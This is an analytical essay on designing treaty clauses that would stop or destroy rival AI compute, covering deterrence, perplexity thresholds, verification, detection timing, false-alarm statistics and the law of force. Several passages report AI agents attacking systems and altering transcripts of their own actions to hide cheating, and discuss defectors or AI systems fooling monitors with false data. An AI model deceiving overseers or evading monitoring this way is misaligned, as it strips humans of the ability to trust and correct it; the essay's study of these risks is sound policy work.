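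OpenAI took 12 days from the start of the main attack to trace it to its own agents, though it owned the computers and could read the agents' reasoning. If a 72-hour reporting deadline ran from the start of an incident, OpenAI would have missed it more than a week before it knew there was anything to report. Starting the clock at discovery instead would give companies a reason not to look hard for incidents.

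OpenAI said afterwards that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and it has since improved its monitoring. Detection could therefore take less than 12 days. But inspectors from a rival state would start with much less access than OpenAI had, and might face a government trying to deceive them.

### Whether MAIM needs precise red lines

MAIM has no declared list of chips and no agreed inspectors, so states would have to work out from espionage and public information whether a rival had gone too far. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that they would often get it wrong. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that it was racing towards superintelligence. Or it might watch the data centres closely and miss a new algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek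 released R1, which had cost much less to develop than comparable American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

Arnold adds that AI progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. At least a dozen American laboratories and several in Europe are doing the work, and each side has reason to spread false information about its progress. Even successful spying could make matters worse, because an agent who can see whether a rival is close to superintelligence may also be able to steal its methods.

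Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line and that deterrence does not need a precise one. American generals have indicated that the United States could respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never specified how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja think that if two states still misunderstand each other, the offender would learn from limited early sabotage that it had crossed a line.

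Vague threats can deter. But everyone notices when the power grid fails, whereas an intelligence recursion might look from outside like a busy data centre. Vague laws also work partly because a court decides what "reasonable" means before it punishes anyone, while a state acting under MAIM would interpret the rule and carry out the punishment itself. Ambiguity is therefore easier to accept in a general warning than in a clause that permits destroying a particular facility.

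The argument about speed is harder to settle. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM and co-author of MIRI's draft treaty, argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years. If that proves wrong, they would use better monitoring to enforce earlier red lines with more room for delay. Their reply is fairly strong for today's compute but much weaker for Plan A, which would let the world's compute grow by a factor of thousands.

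### Perplexity as a yardstick

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to pass a certain level until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. A treaty needs a measure that tracks capability more closely than the quantity of computation does, and perplexity might provide one.

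To measure perplexity, a developer gives the model text it has not seen in training and records the probability it assigned to each token, or fragment of a word, that actually came next. If the text has *N* tokens and the model gave the *i*-th one probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, then:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p<sub>i</sub>*, and perplexity = *e*<sup>loss</sup>

A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. The newest models are below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from about 37 percent to more than 45 percent. Over this seemingly small improvement, models went from fluent conversation to what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity.

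Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the proposal on November 30. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommends using perplexity "alongside other evaluations" and suggests that permission to pass the first threshold should depend mainly on whether people can monitor the model. The original proposal did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters.

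Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing the losses of Anthropic's own models. Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that the loss is not enough by itself. Developers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They can then make the model far more capable through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks, without changing the loss. IT之家 gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, using a capability index that Anthropic keeps internally:

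| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. A company could stay within the limit and put its effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that flawed rewards in such training can teach agents to pursue scores at the expense of what their developers want, which is close to what happened at Hugging Face.

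Pachocki had acknowledged several of perplexity's weaknesses. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists them, including that laboratories using different data are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The lowest possible loss is also unknown. As models approach it, smaller improvements in loss will correspond to larger gains in ability, so the gap between a permitted model and a forbidden one could shrink to the size of a measurement error. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

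OpenAI proposed perplexity as a shared standard for developers, not as grounds for an attack. It could help decide which models need closer inspection, but it would be a poor trigger for destruction because a rival could measure it only with access to the right model, which a covert project would not provide. Kaplan's alternatives include capability tests after all training is finished, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors who work inside the company, and a waiting period before a new model helps build the next one. The waiting period looks the most suitable for a treaty because inspectors could check it against dated records.

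### What inspectors can check without new hardware

Verification requires inspectors to confirm that declared data centres are doing what their owners report and that no large undeclared ones exist. They can do much of the second job with satellites, electricity records and sales records. Checking declared data centres is harder because a company will not want to show a rival its customers' data or its models' weights.

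The United Nations brief on verification describes two ways to use hardware to verify compliance. Governments can control where chips go, or manufacturers can change how chips work. Controlling where chips go mostly requires inspectors and paperwork. Devices that show what a chip is computing, without revealing everything else, are still in development. Astral Codex Ten's author, who has recommended grants to groups building them, says they could be ready in one to two years. Kokotajlo's team puts the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars and expects the equipment to add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

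*Verification for International AI Governance* gives an independent estimate that is only slightly less optimistic: a few years with serious effort. It adds that spending on research now would make later agreements cheaper and less risky for national security. But it sees severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas such as weapons. Any clause that covers the chips inside robots would probably face similar obstacles.

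None of these estimates comes from a trial against a government determined to cheat. For the next few years, inspectors could therefore enforce rules about the number and location of chips much more confidently than rules about what the chips do. A clause that takes effect before the new devices are ready would have to rely mainly on the observable triggers.

### Public research logs or periodic audits

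Under Plan A, data centres that train models would publish live logs of their activity, including the designs and training methods they use. Data centres that serve customers would keep users' conversations private. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this is much better than monthly visits by government auditors.

One reason to prefer live logs to monthly audits is that outsiders could start asking questions the same day a violation began. If a violation began on a random day, a monthly audit would find it after about 15 days on average. A company that planned its violation would begin just after the auditors left and have a month before the next audit.

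Auditors may also fail to understand what they see. Kokotajlo imagines a project that looks like harmless alignment research but is in effect training a superintelligence. A few officials might accept the company's explanation, but academics, foreign governments and rival companies would be harder to persuade, and the rivals would have a commercial reason to find the flaw in it.

These are good arguments against relying on audits alone, but public logs also have problems. Someone has to check that the logs are complete and that nobody is doing forbidden research in the private data centres. The agents in the Hugging Face incident altered transcripts of their own earlier actions to hide their cheating, so the recording system would have to be out of reach of the AI it records. Publishing every method also helps covert projects as well as safety researchers. A clause that depends on noticing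 misuse of declared data centres within days probably needs live logs, with inspectors on site to check that they are genuine.

### How much time there is

In Forethought, Davidson first challenges Plan A on the grounds that taking several days to detect a violation may be too slow. By the AI Futures Project's rule of thumb, hundredfold growth in compute by 2033 would shorten a one-year intelligence explosion to 14.6 days, and ten-thousandfold growth by 2040 would shorten it to 14 hours.

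The table compares some plausible delays with those two periods.

| Delay | Length | Share of a 14.6-day explosion | Share of a 14-hour explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a monthly audit, at worst | 30 days | 2 times the whole | 51 times the whole |
| OpenAI tracing the July attack to its agents | 12 days | 82% | 21 times the whole |
| Accused state's time to explain itself under MIRI's draft | 5 days | 34% | 9 times the whole |
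| Council seeking consensus on an urgent technical change | 24 hours | 7% | 1.7 times the whole |
| One-hour chip licences running out | 1 hour | 0.3% | 7% |

In 2033, governments with live monitoring might have time to notice the explosion, demand an explanation and act, but not if they also spent 12 days investigating. By 2040, every delay in the table except the last would be longer than the explosion.

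Enforcers would need to act before the end of the intelligence explosion, because a defector would be copying its models and discoveries elsewhere throughout it. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A addresses this by giving the data centres outside connections so slow that copying a model's weights over them would take decades. If that worked, responding late would do less harm. But a government that controlled the site might be able to add a faster connection, and a short description of a new algorithm would get through even a slow one.

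All of this depends heavily on the rule's factor of five. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so there are no measurements of how its speed varies with compute. The next table keeps the starting length at one year and changes only that factor.

| Speed-up from ten times the compute | Length with 100 times the compute | Length with 10,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 23 days |
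| 3 times | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 5 times | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 10 times | 3.7 days | 53 minutes |

Even the five-day procedure in MIRI's draft would leave more than two weeks in 2040 if the factor were two, but it would be useless if the factor were five. The lower factors may be more realistic at such extremes, because extra chips let researchers run more experiments at once but do not shorten every experiment, and some experiments need the results of others.

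The starting length matters just as much. If an explosion would take three years with the compute available at the start of the deal, all the times in the table triple. The times also assume the use of all the world's compute, and a single defector would have only part of it. Suppose the one-year figure describes the United States with its pre-deal share of 80 percent. With the 35 percent that Plan A gives it in 2040, its explosion would take about 25 hours instead of 14. China, with 20 percent, would need about 37 hours, which is still less time than most governments would need to agree on what was happening.

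Davidson expects a defector to start by compromising the monitoring system, which would limit how much better detection helps. He proposes guardrails to stop AI systems from assisting with this, but acknowledges the difficulty that the people who maintain the monitoring need to look for the same weaknesses to fix them.

A clause triggered by the loss of monitoring would be safer than one that required proof of an explosion. For example, if the logs from a data centre stopped for more than a few hours and the owner refused to admit inspectors, the rival could let the chips' licences lapse. Nobody would have to prove what the chips had been doing, and the owner could regain the licences by restoring the monitoring. Destruction would follow only if the chips kept running. A defector that fed the monitors convincing false data would escape this trigger, so inspectors would also need evidence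 from outside the system, such as power consumption and reports from employees. Monitoring equipment also sometimes fails for innocent reasons, so the rate of such failures matters as much as the speed of detection.

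## How often destruction would be triggered by mistake

A false trigger could come about in at least four ways:

1. A sensor or an analyst makes an error and reports something that did not happen.
2. The observation is correct but officials misunderstand it, for example by taking a legal training run for a forbidden one.
3. A technical fault keeps continue messages from reaching a data centre that has done nothing wrong.
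4. Somebody fakes a violation. This could be a third country, a terrorist group or an AI system.

Nobody has ever operated an AI destruction clause, so there is no measured error rate. The nearest evidence comes from missile warning systems, intelligence failures that led to the use of force, and computer outages.

### What one alarm is worth

Real violations will probably be rare, so most alarms can be false even when the monitoring is good. Suppose, for illustration, that a violation occurs in 1 percent of periods, and that monitors detect 90 percent of violations and raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the periods without one. Over 10,000 periods, they would catch 90 of the 100 violations and raise 495 false alarms in the other 9,900 periods. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15 percent, would be correct.

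Requiring two independent sources to agree would greatly reduce false alarms. Both would detect 81 of the 100 violations (0.9 × 0.9), and both would raise a false alarm in only about 25 of the other 9,900 periods (0.05 × 0.05). About 77 percent of double alarms would therefore be real violations. However, the monitors would miss 19 percent of violations instead of 10 percent.

The gain depends on the two sources making mistakes independently. But two intelligence agencies may rely on the same informant, and two AI monitors with similar training may misread the same log. The table keeps detection at 81 percent and varies only the fraction of each source's false alarms that come from a cause affecting both.

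| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Chance of a false double alarm | Chance that a double alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 77% |
| One fifth | 1.2% | 41% |
| Half | 2.6% | 24% |
| All | 5% | 14% |

In the last row, the second source makes detection slightly worse, because it causes more missed violations without reducing false alarms.

Physicist David Wright argued in *Nuclear Weapons and the Myth of the “Re-Alerting Race”* (2016) that officials are much more likely to believe a false or ambiguous warning during a crisis. If a quarrel over Taiwan led them to raise their estimate of the chance of an AI violation from 1 percent to 20 percent, they would conclude that a single alarm was 82 percent likely to be right. If the real chance of a violation were still 1 percent, the alarm would be only 15 percent likely to be right.

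How sure a government needs to be of a violation before it strikes depends on how bad it thinks each kind of mistake would be. If a mistaken strike does harm *F* and a missed violation does harm *M*, striking does less expected harm than not striking when the probability of a violation is above *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). With equal harms, the threshold is 50 percent. If a missed violation would be nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and even the single alarm in the example would justify a strike. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone should therefore accept many mistaken strikes, and someone who doubts this should accept very few, even if they agree about the evidence of a violation.

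A 1 percent chance of a false trigger each year also adds up to about a 10 percent chance of at least one in ten years (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If the United States and China each held a trigger with that error rate, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one false trigger in ten years would be about 18 percent. Keeping the ten-year risk from a single trigger to 1 percent would require a yearly risk of about 0.1 percent.

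### The error rates nuclear inspectors plan for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections with explicit error rates. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with what they count and measure, to find out whether anyone has removed nuclear material. The 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary lists three common levels for the chance of detecting a removal: 20 percent (low), 50 percent (medium) and 90 percent (high). The IAEA generally sets the chance of a false alarm at a small value, such as 1 percent. The 2001 edition allowed up to 5 percent.

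The earlier example therefore combined the agency's high detection level with its older limit on false alarms. If violations were as rare as in that example, reducing the false alarm rate to 1 percent would raise the chance that an alarm is correct from 15 to 48 percent. With the low detection level and the same 1 percent rate, the chance would be 17 percent.

These are planning targets, and actual performance can be worse. The nuclear physicist Thomas Cochran explained in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005) that an advisory group proposed the original values in 1977 as provisional guidelines. The IAEA cautions that inspectors may test the right container and still fail to notice that something is missing.

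The agency's method also shows how reducing false alarms makes violations harder to detect. At a plant that handles uranium powder, the records and the measurements never match exactly. Inspectors might treat a discrepancy as significant when it exceeds two standard deviations of the expected measurement error, or only when it exceeds three. An honest plant would exceed two about 4.6 percent of the time and three about 0.3 percent. If a violator removed an amount equal to three standard deviations, the lower threshold would catch this 84 percent of the time and the higher one 50 percent. Repeating the measurements would reduce random errors, but not an error that affects all of them equally, such as one caused by a badly calibrated scale.

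Counting chips should be easier than weighing nuclear material in powder form. Where nuclear material comes in separate items, such as fuel rods, the IAEA expects no discrepancy and investigates any it finds. Inspectors could do the same with declared chips, although many discrepancies would turn out to be clerical mistakes. Working out what the chips are computing is more like weighing powder, because the evidence is a matter of degree.

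An IAEA alarm leads to an investigation, and the agency keeps false alarms down partly to save its inspectors' time. A 1 percent error rate is reasonable for that purpose but far too high for destroying a data centre. The agency's procedures may also be too slow. A state with all its preparations complete could turn plutonium metal into weapon parts in seven to ten days, while the agency aims to detect the theft within one month. Cochran considered seven to ten days too little time for diplomacy to work. Detection under a destruction clause would have to be more accurate and much faster than these inspections.

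### The record of missile warning

The best counts of false alarms in a system built to trigger force come from NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. Two US senators investigated it after a series of false alerts. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted the conference calls that officers held to assess what their sensors had picked up:

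| Type of call | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine assessment | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment, with senior commanders | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack, with the president | 0 | 0 |

A possible threat appeared about eight times a month, and one reached senior commanders every four or five months, but none was an attack. Officers dismissed nearly all of them at the lowest level, which suggests that many false alarms are tolerable if people have time to sort through them. The sensors had to be sensitive enough not to miss a real launch, and Hart and Goldwater described balancing that sensitivity against false alarms as a continuing problem.

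The next table covers the alarms that came closest to a response, along with later ones from 1983 and 1995.

| Date | What caused the alarm | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| October 3, 1979 | A radar in Oregon detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit | Commanders assessed the report and found no attack |
| November 9, 1979 | Data from a simulated attack entered the live system | Radars showed no missiles |
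| March 15, 1980 | One of four missiles in a Soviet training launch seemed to threaten North America | Commanders assessed the launch and ended the call |
| June 3 and 6, 1980 | A faulty chip inserted false missile counts into messages | Sensors showed no missiles, and on June 3 the command posts' displays disagreed |
| September 1983 | A Soviet system took sunlight reflected from clouds for five American missiles | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would be much larger |
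| November 1983 | Soviet leaders feared that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for an attack, and readied nuclear forces | An American general, Leonard Perroots, advised against responding in kind |
| January 1995 | Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible submarine missile | Officers saw that it was not heading for Russia |

The accounts of 1983 come from Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*. Historians disagree about how dangerous Able Archer was. Norway had told Russia about the 1995 launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

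The March 1980 alarm began when sensors correctly detected a Soviet missile launched from the Kuril Islands. Such launches were not unusual, but this missile's projected track included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) by William Odom, a White House military aide. Better sensors would not have prevented the alarm, because it involved no technical fault.

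The June 1980 failures are especially relevant to "continue" messages. NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip began turning some zeros into twos. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Engineers then changed the software to recognise the fault, but the change did not immediately work when the fault recurred three days later, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

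Explaining a false alarm can take much longer than responding to it. On November 9, 1979, ten fighters and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off after a false alarm of nuclear attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes the alarm to a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) disputes this, describing test software whose output somehow reached the live displays. NORAD (1980) investigated for four months, and its commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. A government that destroyed a data centre by mistake might also wait months to learn why.

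Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alerts had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the data to be false. The political scientist Scott Sagan is less confident, arguing that the outcome could have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time or if relations had been tenser.

The absence of any mistaken nuclear launch is weaker evidence that false triggering is rare than it seems. In 1960, a radar system in Greenland reported a missile attack after detecting echoes from the moon. If the risk has been the same every year since then, 66 years without a mistaken launch are still compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 4 percent (at 95 percent confidence). The officers involved also had an extremely strong reason to doubt their instruments, since a mistaken launch would probably have destroyed their own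 country. Switching off a rival's chips for a day would be far less dangerous, so officials might do it on weaker evidence.

### Telling whether an AI takeoff has begun

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, contends that a threat to destroy compute would deter less well than a nuclear threat because the signal is less clear. Radars in Siberia, Greenland and Canada can detect missiles and bombers, so the United States knows it would see a Russian launch, Russia knows this, and the United States knows that Russia knows.

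An AI takeoff, meaning the start of an intelligence explosion, has no such signal. The critic asks readers to imagine that the only warning of a nuclear launch was a consensus among experts notorious for disagreeing. A government would then doubt that its rival would respond to a real launch. It would also worry more that the rival would attack for unrelated reasons, such as a president's instability or the pursuit of economic advantage. The same ambiguity would therefore cause both missed violations and false triggers.

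The NORAD counts show that missile warning is less clear than this comparison suggests, since satellites picked up enough misleading heat sources to keep officers busy every day. But the officers had two advantages that AI monitors would lack. They could compare each reading with earlier Soviet launches, whereas nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. They could also settle a warning within about half an hour, because by then the missiles would have either landed or not. A suspicion about secret research can last for months without anything happening to disprove it.

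The critic also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling such disputes before they lead to destruction. The plan's defenders replied that research transparency and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even without such a procedure, and that they would welcome a better design. The plan may well be an improvement overall, but that does not reduce the risk of a false trigger. Observable triggers, such as the expulsion of inspectors, would reduce that risk, but they could miss an intelligence explosion that begins while the inspectors are still there.

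### Al-Shifa and Iraq

Governments have also used force based on mistaken or doubtful intelligence. On August 20, 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa, the United States fired cruise missiles at al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. An agent had collected soil near the factory, and a laboratory found EMPTA in it, a chemical used to make the nerve gas VX. According to The New York Review of Books, the CIA concluded that only VX production could explain the amount.

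At a briefing quoted by The Independent, officials expressed "high confidence" that the al-Shifa factory made the chemical, and one said they knew of no commercial products sold from it. But the factory made medicines. Maureen Rouhi reported in *Analytical credibility* (1999) that the government released few details of the test, which made it hard for other chemists to judge the result.

The pieces of evidence that seemed to support one another were not all independent. A declassified memo from the Clinton Library (2026) argues that Sudan could not have made VX without foreign help, most likely from Iraq. One reason for suspecting Iraq was that it was the only other country known to have tried the method that uses EMPTA, but that reason held only if the soil sample was right. The memo also mentions that a few intelligence sources denied any link between the factory's owner and Osama bin Laden.

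The State Department's intelligence bureau also questioned the evidence, and President Clinton wondered whether the missiles had hit the right target, according to the journalist Roy Gutman, quoted by 911plus. In a February 1999 briefing published by FAS (1999), a Pentagon spokesman still called the factory a legitimate target. In later testimony, a former al-Qaeda member pointed to a different compound a few miles away. It is still unclear whether the laboratory was wrong, the soil came from somewhere else, or the chemical was there for another reason.

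The invasion of Iraq in 2003 followed errors on a much larger scale. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Two of the mistakes correspond closely to ways in which an AI clause could go wrong:

- **Misunderstood equipment:** Iraq really had tried to buy thousands of aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for uranium centrifuges, while specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were for rockets, and the specialists were right.
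- **An invented story:** An Iraqi defector whom intelligence agencies called Curveball described mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist. In 2011 he said he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

Some Bush administration officials also argued that Iraq had strong ties to al-Qaeda (The Washington Times, 2004). The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 found no evidence of "a collaborative, operational relationship". Clinton had also believed that cooperation between Iraq and al-Qaeda might have brought chemical weapons to Sudan (OODA Loop, 2004). The suspicion thus contributed to two uses of force under different presidents, and when it came up again in 2003, officials could easily have mistaken its age and familiarity for confirmation.

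Neither target could do much to retaliate against the United States, which may be why doubtful evidence was enough. China could do far more, so the United States would probably want stronger evidence before attacking it. But the MIRI draft also allows force against weaker countries on "credible evidence", and American officials would probably have said that their evidence in 1998 and 2003 met that standard.

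### Signals that fail to arrive

Commercial computer systems often depend on certificates, files that prove the identity of a computer or program and expire on a set date. When someone forgets to renew one, equipment with no other fault can stop working everywhere at once. A failure in the system that checks software licences can have a similar effect.

| Event | What failed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
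| Windows, August 2007 | Microsoft's licence-checking servers | Thousands of legitimate copies marked as counterfeit for about 19 hours |
| VMware, August 2008 | Expiry code left in an update | Customers could not start virtual machines for about a day |
| Ericsson, December 2018 | An expired certificate in network software | Tens of millions of people in Britain lost mobile data for most of a day, and millions in Japan lost service for over four hours |
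| Firefox, May 2019 | An expired certificate | Most users' browser add-ons stopped working, and the first fix took about half a day |

All of these lasted longer than an hour, so a comparable fault would have shut down chips with one-hour licences. Two-day licences would probably have kept most of the chips running. But they could also delay a deliberate shutdown by up to two days, which would be tolerable if an intelligence explosion took two weeks, as estimated for 2033, but not if it took 14 hours, as estimated for 2040.

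A grace period protects a data centre when messages stop arriving, but not when it receives a valid-looking command to stop its chips. The Windows failure shows how this kind of error can happen. Microsoft had designed its system to treat copies as legitimate if the servers were unreachable, but someone had put unfinished code on the live servers, which stayed online and returned wrong results.

Tolerating a few missed messages would greatly reduce stoppages from ordinary losses of signal. Suppose the chips in each data centre stop whenever an hourly message fails to arrive, and one message in a million fails. Each site would then have about a 0.9 percent chance of a stoppage each year, and the chance of at least one among 100 sites would be 58 percent. If the chips stopped only after three failures in a row, independent failures would almost never stop them. The remaining stoppages would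 come from expired certificates, broken cables and software faults, which block every message until somebody makes a repair.

### Faked violations

A third party might want the United States and China to destroy each other's compute. A country with few advanced chips would gain relative to both, and a terrorist group might want the damage itself. In *Prove It Before You Use It* (2023), Johnathan Falcone, Jonathan Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues describe a similar danger in missile warning. They expect a nuclear rival to care more about hiding real missiles, and a terrorist group or weaker state to care more about faking missiles to provoke a war between others.

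Curveball needed only a convincing story, but someone trying to mislead AI monitoring could also, for example, fake sensor data or forge sales records. An AI system might also create false evidence. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents altered transcripts to hide their own cheating. An AI with similar access could alter records to make an innocent company look guilty, although no one has reported a case of this.

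Officials may be slow to suspect deception if the monitoring has worked well for years. Falcone and colleagues point out that a warning system is nearly always correct when it reports no attack, because attacks are rare. Its operators come to trust it, especially if they can't see the raw data, and then trust its first alarm as well. Likewise, five years of correct reports that nobody is cheating would be very weak evidence that an AI monitor's first accusation was true.

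Multiplying the error rates of independent sensors also underestimates the risk of a false alarm when someone fakes a violation, because the deception may give the same false reading to sensors that would never fail together by accident. Inspectors would be most useful in these cases, since they could go to the site and check whether the chips existed and what they were being used for.

### Safeguards and what they cost in speed

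Most protections against a false trigger work by adding time, and a violator could use that time too.

| Safeguard | Mistakes it helps prevent or limit | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Grace period | Lost signals | Its full length, from hours to days |
| Switching chips off before destroying them | Permanent damage from any kind of mistake | Little delay in stopping the chips; days or more before destruction |
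| Independent channels | Sensor errors and some fakes | The wait for the slowest source, and more missed violations |
| Hotline | Misunderstandings and accidents | Minutes to days, depending on the reply |
| Separate test systems and message formats | Test data and garbled messages | Almost none |

After the false alerts, NORAD moved its software testing to a separate site and removed the space for the number of missiles from its line-check message. It also added a display that let its staff see what it was sending to other command posts, which they could not see before. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* says these changes should prevent a repeat of the June 1980 alerts. None of the changes delayed the warning of a real attack. Builders of a continue-message system could adopt all three.

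Switching chips off before destroying them is probably the most valuable safeguard, because new licences can undo a mistake. A shutdown would still be a serious step once AI runs much of the economy, and officials might order one too readily because it is reversible. It also wouldn't work if the violator had disabled the locks, because the chips would keep running. Drafters could allow quick destruction in that case, since chips running without a licence are strong evidence of cheating.

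Independent channels worked well in missile warning because the instruments measured different things. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket engine, and radars detected the missile itself several minutes later. For a data centre, the equivalents might be activity logs, electricity use and reports from on-site inspectors. Logs and electricity meters can show a change in seconds, but an inspector may need hours to understand an unfamiliar experiment.

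A hotline is most useful when one side knows that an alarming event is harmless. The United States and the Soviet Union had one throughout this period and updated the agreement in 1976, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Yet five days after the alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent President Carter an anxious message prompted by press reports. One State Department adviser considered the American reply gratuitously insulting. A treaty could require a call within an hour of any alarm, with named officials on duty. But a violator would also offer a plausible explanation, so the call should not extend the deadline for admitting inspectors.

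Falcone and colleagues support a different way to gain time: a president responds to a missile warning with a delayed order, which he can cancel if the warning proves false. The delay is possible because enough nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. Wright also notes that submarines at sea are under little pressure to launch quickly. Exposed data centres have no such protection, so a delayed order would suit a destruction clause only while an intelligence explosion would take much longer than the delay.

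### Finding out the real error rate

Governments could measure part of the error rate by running the monitoring system for several years with no trigger attached and investigating every alarm. That trial is still some way off. Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection, trustworthy reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

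A trial would also be better at finding common faults than at ruling out rare ones. As a rule of thumb, if a system runs for *n* years without a false alarm, one can be 95 percent confident that its yearly rate of false alarms is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that a single system's rate is below 1 percent would therefore take about 300 years. Testing 100 data centres for three years would provide 300 site-years of evidence, but only about faults that strike one site at a time. An expired certificate or a flaw in a shared AI monitor would affect all 100 together, and such failures could still happen every few years even if none occurred during the trial.

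## Who may order destruction, and whether the order can be automated

A destruction clause has to name who may give the order, because nobody has the right to act on an alarm just because it is correct. The order could come from the UN Security Council, a council created by the treaty, the rival government alone, or an automatic mechanism. Who may give it depends partly on what it would do, because international law treats bombing a data centre very differently from letting its chips' licences expire.

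### When the law allows force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against one another. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. A published threat to bomb a rival's data centres could therefore be illegal even if nobody carries it out.

The UN Charter's ban on force has two exceptions. The first is that the Security Council can authorise force when it finds a threat to peace, and its decisions bind all UN members, including those outside an AI treaty. This is the firmest legal basis available, but it takes nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto the decision. The United States and China are permanent members, so the Council could not act against either of them, or probably against their close allies. The Council can also be slow, and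 took almost four months to authorise force after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. In 1950 it took two days to recommend military help for South Korea, but only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings.

The other exception is self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, so a government acting alone would have to argue that it could strike before an attack occurred. Some lawyers reject all anticipatory self-defence. Many accept it if an attack is imminent, using a test that the American secretary of state Daniel Webster set out in an 1842 letter: the need to act must leave no time for deliberation. In 2002 the Bush administration claimed a wider right to act against threats that were still forming, but few governments accepted it. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor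 in 1981.

The "preventive sabotage" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe under MAIM has the weakest legal basis of all the proposals, because there may be no attack to anticipate. The danger could come from an accident, or the owner might never use its AI against anyone. This problem remains even if an intelligence explosion takes only hours, which might seem to pass the test of imminence. Preventive sabotage is also the quickest proposal to order, because only one government has to decide, but that government may be wrong about what its rival is doing.

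### What consent can change

A government can lawfully invite foreign forces to act on its territory. It is much less clear whether it can give irrevocable permission years ahead in a treaty. The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey to "take action" to preserve Cyprus's constitutional order. Turkey relied on the treaty when it invaded in 1974, but Cyprus denied that the treaty could override the UN Charter's ban on force. The African Union's founding treaty lets the union intervene in a member state over genocide or war crimes, but in 2016 African leaders declined to send troops to Burundi against its government's wishes.

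Advance consent would matter most against a violator, but a violator would also be the first to withdraw it. Drafters can make a strike easier to defend legally afterwards by naming the sites and the permitted acts, and by stating that consent lasts through the notice period for leaving the agreement. These terms could not settle the dispute about the Charter.

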